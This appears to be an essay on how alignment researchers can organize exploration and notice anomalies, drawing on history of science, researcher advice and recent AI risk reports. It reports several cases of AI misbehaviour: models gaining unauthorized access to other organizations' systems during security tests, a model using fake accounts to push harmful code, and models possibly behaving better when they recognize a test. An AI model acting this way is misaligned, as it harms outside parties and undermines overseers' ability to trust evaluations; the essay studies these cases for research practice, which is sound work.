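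Expectations in alignment research are often vague because there is little theory behind them, whereas Hahn and Strassmann's barium stood out because physicists had firm expectations. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) says a project might start with the question of what changes in a language model when developers train it to chat, or with just a feeling that there must be something interesting about how chat models behave. Neither starting point predicts a specific result, so researchers have to rely partly on comparisons with an unmodified model to recognize when a result is unexpected.

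Weak theory doesn't prevent discoveries, though. In Yaqub's account of lithium treatment, John Cade guessed that a problem with uric acid caused mania, and he injected uric acid in the form of a lithium salt. His guess was wrong, but it led him to a useful experiment. Further tests showed that other lithium salts worked equally well, which meant that lithium was the active ingredient.

Software faults cause many oddities in AI research. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Faults can also go unnoticed for months. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk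 Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content. Contaminated dishes can mislead biologists, but a software fault can produce the same believable number every time someone reruns the experiment.

Unlike bacteria, a language model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model recognizes it every time. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press an outside software developer to accept harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from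 the models' awareness of being tested. The evaluation group METR (2026) had raised the same problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with the report was that evaluation awareness might make the results of alignment tests less reliable.

Company secrecy limits who can see a result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers. The redactions may be sensible, but they make network-emergent serendipity harder, since outsiders can't explain a result they haven't seen. Chain found Fleming's paper in a literature search nine years after it was published, and he could not have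 found an internal company document that way.

Alignment researchers may not have nine years to wait. If AI speeds up AI research considerably, a finding about today's models could be out of date before anyone with the right knowledge comes across it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

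### Looking for novelty and ruling out danger

Unlike Fleming and Rosenberg, who only had to show that something new existed, alignment researchers also have to show that something dangerous is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment that is present in most situations. It supports this with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the methods used to train the current models, and the company's alignment tests. These arguments reinforce one another only if they don't fail for the same reason. Evaluation awareness could weaken more than one of them, and Anthropic lists it among the report's limitations.

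In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

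Ruling out a dangerous behaviour is harder than showing that it exists, which takes only one clear case. If *n* independent tests find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a case. Those tests also have to resemble real use, and no number of them is enough if the model behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

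Exploration is valuable for safety because it can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for. But a period without surprises is weak evidence that a model is safe, particularly if researchers kept looking in the same places.

### Which findings are likely to transfer

The table gives a judgment on whether each main finding carries over. There is no direct test, so the judgments are based on whether the conditions behind a finding also hold in alignment research.

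| Finding | Likely to transfer? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing surprises in a group produces more explanations | Yes | No single member knows enough to explain every result |
| Open scientists gain more than narrow ones from unfamiliar reading | Only with changes | Useful ideas are in journals that people come across |
| Mixing fields helps | Yes for neighbouring fields, doubtful for distant ones | People understand enough of one another's work |
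| Long funding that tolerates failure leads to more important papers | Only with changes | A failed project costs years |
| Small teams are more original | No | The number of people largely determines how a team works |
| Limited sloppiness reveals hidden causes | Only with changes | Someone can work out afterwards what varied |
| Undirected search can beat search guided by a goal or theory | Only with changes | The range of possibilities is limited and failures are harmless |

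Group discussion is the safest of these findings to carry over because the reason for it does not depend on biology. Someone who notices that a finetuned model is behaving oddly may not know how the scoring program works or what another team saw last month. Perez asks people to bring plots and tables to weekly meetings, partly because others may notice things that the researcher missed. But he also thinks researchers should have so many results that they bring only the most important ones to a weekly meeting with their supervisor. A researcher could easily leave out a strange result from a control condition, and Baker warned that neglecting such results can backfire. A team could reserve five minutes of each meeting for a result that nobody can explain.

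The reshelving study's finding about openness is harder to apply because it concerns what scientists cite, and Perez considers reading papers generally less useful than running experiments, except when starting a project or when other work is closely related. Neel Nanda, who led an interpretability team at Google DeepMind when he wrote his guide, says that recognizing which anomalies are interesting is part of "research taste", which comes from a deep understanding of the field. He also thinks that following one's curiosity works well only once a researcher has good intuitions, which take time to develop. This fits the view that a prepared mind is an experienced one, and researchers do seem to need to know how models normally behave. But models change so quickly that some of this knowledge will soon be out of date. For alignment research, the more useful kind of openness is probably a willingness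 to ask questions outside the assignment, as Betley did when he asked a model trained on code about human values.

The useful analogies Dunbar observed mostly came from related organisms. The alignment equivalent would be a group of people who finetune models, study their internals, test their security and build the software for experiments, since they can follow one another's results. The engineer who builds the software may be especially valuable because so many odd results turn out to be bugs. There is less reason to expect much from adding a specialist in a distant subject, because Shi and Evans found the large benefit for outsiders in papers that had already succeeded in getting published.

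The Howard Hughes appointments lasted five years, long enough for a biologist to recover from a failed project. An alignment researcher can run dozens of failed experiments during a one-year grant, so the length of funding matters less. Permission to change direction still matters, because someone who has promised a particular result may not be free to pursue a better one. Short timelines are a reason not to rely on work that would be useful only in twenty years, but they don't justify giving researchers insecure jobs, since a person with a secure job can still change projects every month.

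Staying with one method for too long is also risky. Sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into separate, understandable features, attracted a great deal of work. In the summary of an interview with Nanda, the podcaster Robert Wiblin calls them the field's biggest bet and says they have not lived up to initial expectations. Much simpler probes, which test whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information, did surprisingly well. This is only one case, and the bet may have been reasonable at the time, but it shows why researchers who commit to a method for a long time need to compare it regularly with a simple alternative.

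The evidence for small teams is weak, and it is even less useful for AI research, where one person can direct many research agents. A team of three might produce as much as a large group and have some of the same trouble keeping track of the work.

Delbrück's limited sloppiness worked because accidental variation revealed a cause that nobody had considered. In software, a researcher can vary the random starting point, the wording of the questions or the length of training on purpose, and a program can record exactly what changed. A team could have discovered grokking deliberately rather than through forgetfulness, by letting one training run in twenty continue far beyond the usual stopping point. Carelessness has also become more dangerous. The configuration mistake in Anthropic's security tests affected organizations outside the research.

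Undirected search has the same problem with language models as novelty search had in the maze without outer walls. Researchers could ask a model endless questions, and most of the new ones would be uninteresting. Undirected search works better when there is a limited list of things to try. For example, researchers can look for glitch tokens by testing every token in a model's vocabulary.

Dubova and colleagues' simulations may be more relevant to safety testing than to discovery. The theory-guided scientists in those simulations became too confident about their theories, and someone who tests only for the kinds of misalignment current theories describe may become too confident about a model in the same way. Finding one rare and dangerous behaviour still requires a guided search. A safety team therefore needs some tests aimed at known dangers and others chosen to cover a wide range of ordinary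 use.

### How alignment researchers advise organizing exploration

Nanda divides research into four stages:

1. *Ideation*: choose a problem, often with a mentor's help.
2. *Exploration*: learn as much as possible about it, without needing a hypothesis.
3. *Understanding*: test specific hypotheses and look for other explanations.
4. *Distillation*: reduce the findings to a few claims, strengthen the evidence for each and write them up.

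He thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they are in the third stage when they are still in the second. They feel they should have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and worry when they don't. He recommends that they run many quick experiments, look at the data in different ways and keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time they spend. He also expects people to return to exploration when a later experiment produces an anomaly or doesn't make sense.

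The third and fourth stages require much more scepticism. Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, warns that many research insights will be false by default, so researchers have to actively doubt their own. Writing helps because it often exposes gaps in the evidence. Nanda usually tells the people he supervises to begin the final stage a month before a conference deadline, which leaves time for experiments they hadn't realized they needed.

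Perez divides projects differently, into exploration, execution and writing, and expects execution to take the vast majority of the time. To explore an idea, he starts with the simplest test and moves to a more demanding one only if necessary. A researcher first sends 10 to 100 messages to existing models, then adds a few examples of the desired behaviour to the prompt, then has the model produce many answers and selects the best, and then tries finetuning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, is generally a last resort because it is slow and needs complicated code.

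Perez's priorities for collaborators are also practical. Implementation speed counts for 45%, the ability to get things to work for 25%, and choosing the research direction for 20%, with communication and other qualities making up the rest. Noticing odd results is not on the list, although he encourages people to treat any experiment that teaches them something as a success. Fast work gives researchers more chances to see something unexpected, but someone who is trying to improve a metric may respond to a surprise by fixing it. Dunbar's students showed this weakness when they kept trying to produce the result they had set out to find.

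Fellowship programmes now teach similar methods to beginners. MAIA, the AI alignment group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects its fellows to be able to describe exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation, and to design fast experiments that yield as much information as possible. Its recommended readings include Nanda, Perez and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. Perez also recommends Steinhardt's advice to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible. Because these sources draw on one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. In most of them, successful researchers describe what worked for them. Their habits, like Fleming's habit of keeping old plates, may be just as common among people whose projects failed.

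### The case for targeted agendas

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that some people in AI safety love to ask how, concretely, a line of research will lead to good outcomes. But he thinks the future is hard to predict, and that people who understand something potentially dangerous are probably safer than people who don't. Polanyi made a similar argument about basic science. This argument is a good reason to fund some work without a promised use, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two such projects when time and money are limited.

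Nanda has himself moved towards more targeted work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team gave up ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and turned to safety problems in current models. The team now checks its progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for its actual goal. The researchers quickly find out if a complicated method for studying a model does no better on these tasks than simply asking the model.

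Choosing a problem for practical reasons is compatible with open-ended exploration, because a team can still have no fixed idea of how to solve it. Paul Ehrlich was looking for a chemical that would selectively kill disease-causing organisms, and according to Yaqub his drug Salvarsan was the 606th preparation. Aslan and colleagues also found no sign in their data on NIH grants that targeted calls keep scientists closer to their stated subjects. The stronger objection to targeting is that a proxy task used to measure progress could penalize a promising method in its early stages, as happened to robots scored by their distance from the goal in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze. Using several different tasks would reduce this risk, as would letting a researcher argue for continuing despite a poor score.

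Researchers also disagree about how long to persist. Nanda advises newcomers to work in one- or two-week sprints and then change projects unless the current one is going very well. But he warns in *My Research Process* that people who switch all the time without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Short sprints suit a field in which most ideas fail quickly, but not an effect that appears only after a long wait, like grokking, or one that someone has to see several times before taking it seriously.

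### Practices and what they cost

No good trial has tested any of the following practices in alignment research. The best argument for most of them is that they take little time and address a known way of missing or misreading a surprise. The time estimates are illustrative and assume a team of eight.

**Having another person rerun a surprising result** has the strongest justification, because independent reruns remove false alarms quickly. The second person should write a new scoring program and change the wording and setting of the test, in case the model recognized the first version. If the team checks one surprise a week and each check takes two days, this takes up 5% of its working time. A failed rerun on a different model doesn't prove that the original result was a false alarm. Betley's team found much stronger emergent misalignment in GPT-4o than in any open model it tried, so a group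 that checked only open models might have dismissed a real effect.

A research agent could do much of this work, but someone should check what it measured. METR (2026) saw Claude Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information on an open-ended research task.

Someone has to read raw outputs to find the rare bad answers that an average hides. Reading 60 answers is enough to catch most faults that affect 5% of answers, and it takes half an hour at 30 seconds each. This is practical for one finetuned model but impossible for everything a large company produces.

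Anthropic's investigation of its security tests shows how large the problem can be. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While assembling files to share with METR, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reviewing those at one minute each would have taken a person about 80 years of full-time work. The wider search found no other cases as serious.

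Automated reading is unavoidable at this scale, but it finds what someone has set it to look for. A person should also read a small random sample with no particular fault in mind. Preparing material for an outside reviewer helps in a similar way, because people look again at files they thought they had dealt with.

**Writing predictions before a run.** In experiments with charts, people who stated their expectations first made more correct inferences, but in another study, people who did this explored less. The practice may be especially useful in a field with little theory, because it turns a vague expectation into one that a result can contradict. It also prevents people from claiming afterwards that they had expected the result. Nanda considers making predictions and checking them one of the best ways to learn research judgment.

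During exploration, it is enough to guess whether a score will rise, fall or stay the same. At two minutes per guess, someone who starts 20 runs a week would spend about 40 minutes a week on this. A full prediction, with a fixed measure and a definition of failure, can take several hours and makes sense only when the team is ready to test a specific claim. A bigger problem than the time is that people may stop examining the results once they know whether their prediction was right, so they should also read some outputs unrelated to it.

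**Logging anomalies.** Nanda recommends keeping a "highlights doc" of interesting results to make connections between them easier to spot. Perez keeps a running document of plots and observations for each project. The historical evidence for such records is indirect but fairly consistent. Warren took the stomach bacteria seriously because he kept seeing them, and when the scientists Dunbar studied drew analogies from memory, they often used earlier experiments in their own laboratory.

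Writing an entry takes perhaps five minutes if it includes the model version, the data and the settings needed to repeat the run. The whole team would also need to spend an hour a month reading the log, which takes eight person-hours. Without that hour, the log will probably become a long list of bugs that nobody opens. Recording how many runs produced nothing odd would let the team estimate how often its surprises turn out to be real.

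**Revisiting shelved experiments.** On his second attempt, Thomas worked out why his rabbits' ears had drooped, and emergent misalignment came from an experiment that Betley had put aside. These examples are selected in hindsight, since people rarely write about shelved experiments that fail again. A better reason to expect results from revisiting AI experiments is that the original obstacle often disappears. A new model may be able to do a task that the old one could not, or a training run may become affordable.

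Retrying an abandoned experiment might take two or three days, partly because old code stops working. Retrying the whole backlog would mostly waste time. It would be more efficient to record why each experiment stopped and retry it only if that reason no longer applies. An experiment that failed because its idea was wrong doesn't need to be retried.

**Reserving a share of time and compute** is the most expensive practice and has the least direct evidence. Neither the Howard Hughes comparison nor any of the natural experiments isolated the effect of free time. The best argument for it is that Thomas had time to study the rabbits' floppy ears only when his main project had stalled, and that Dunbar's scientists never followed up on some surprises.

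If a team of eight reserves 10% of its time and computing budget, the time alone costs almost one full-time salary. The computing share could be smaller at first, because Perez's early tests often need only a chat window, but a team with time and no computing power may be unable to check whether an effect is real. A manager could start by reserving 5% for following up results in the anomaly log, then compare what comes of it with the team's planned work after six months. The trial would also show whether people use the reserved time or give it up whenever a deadline approaches.
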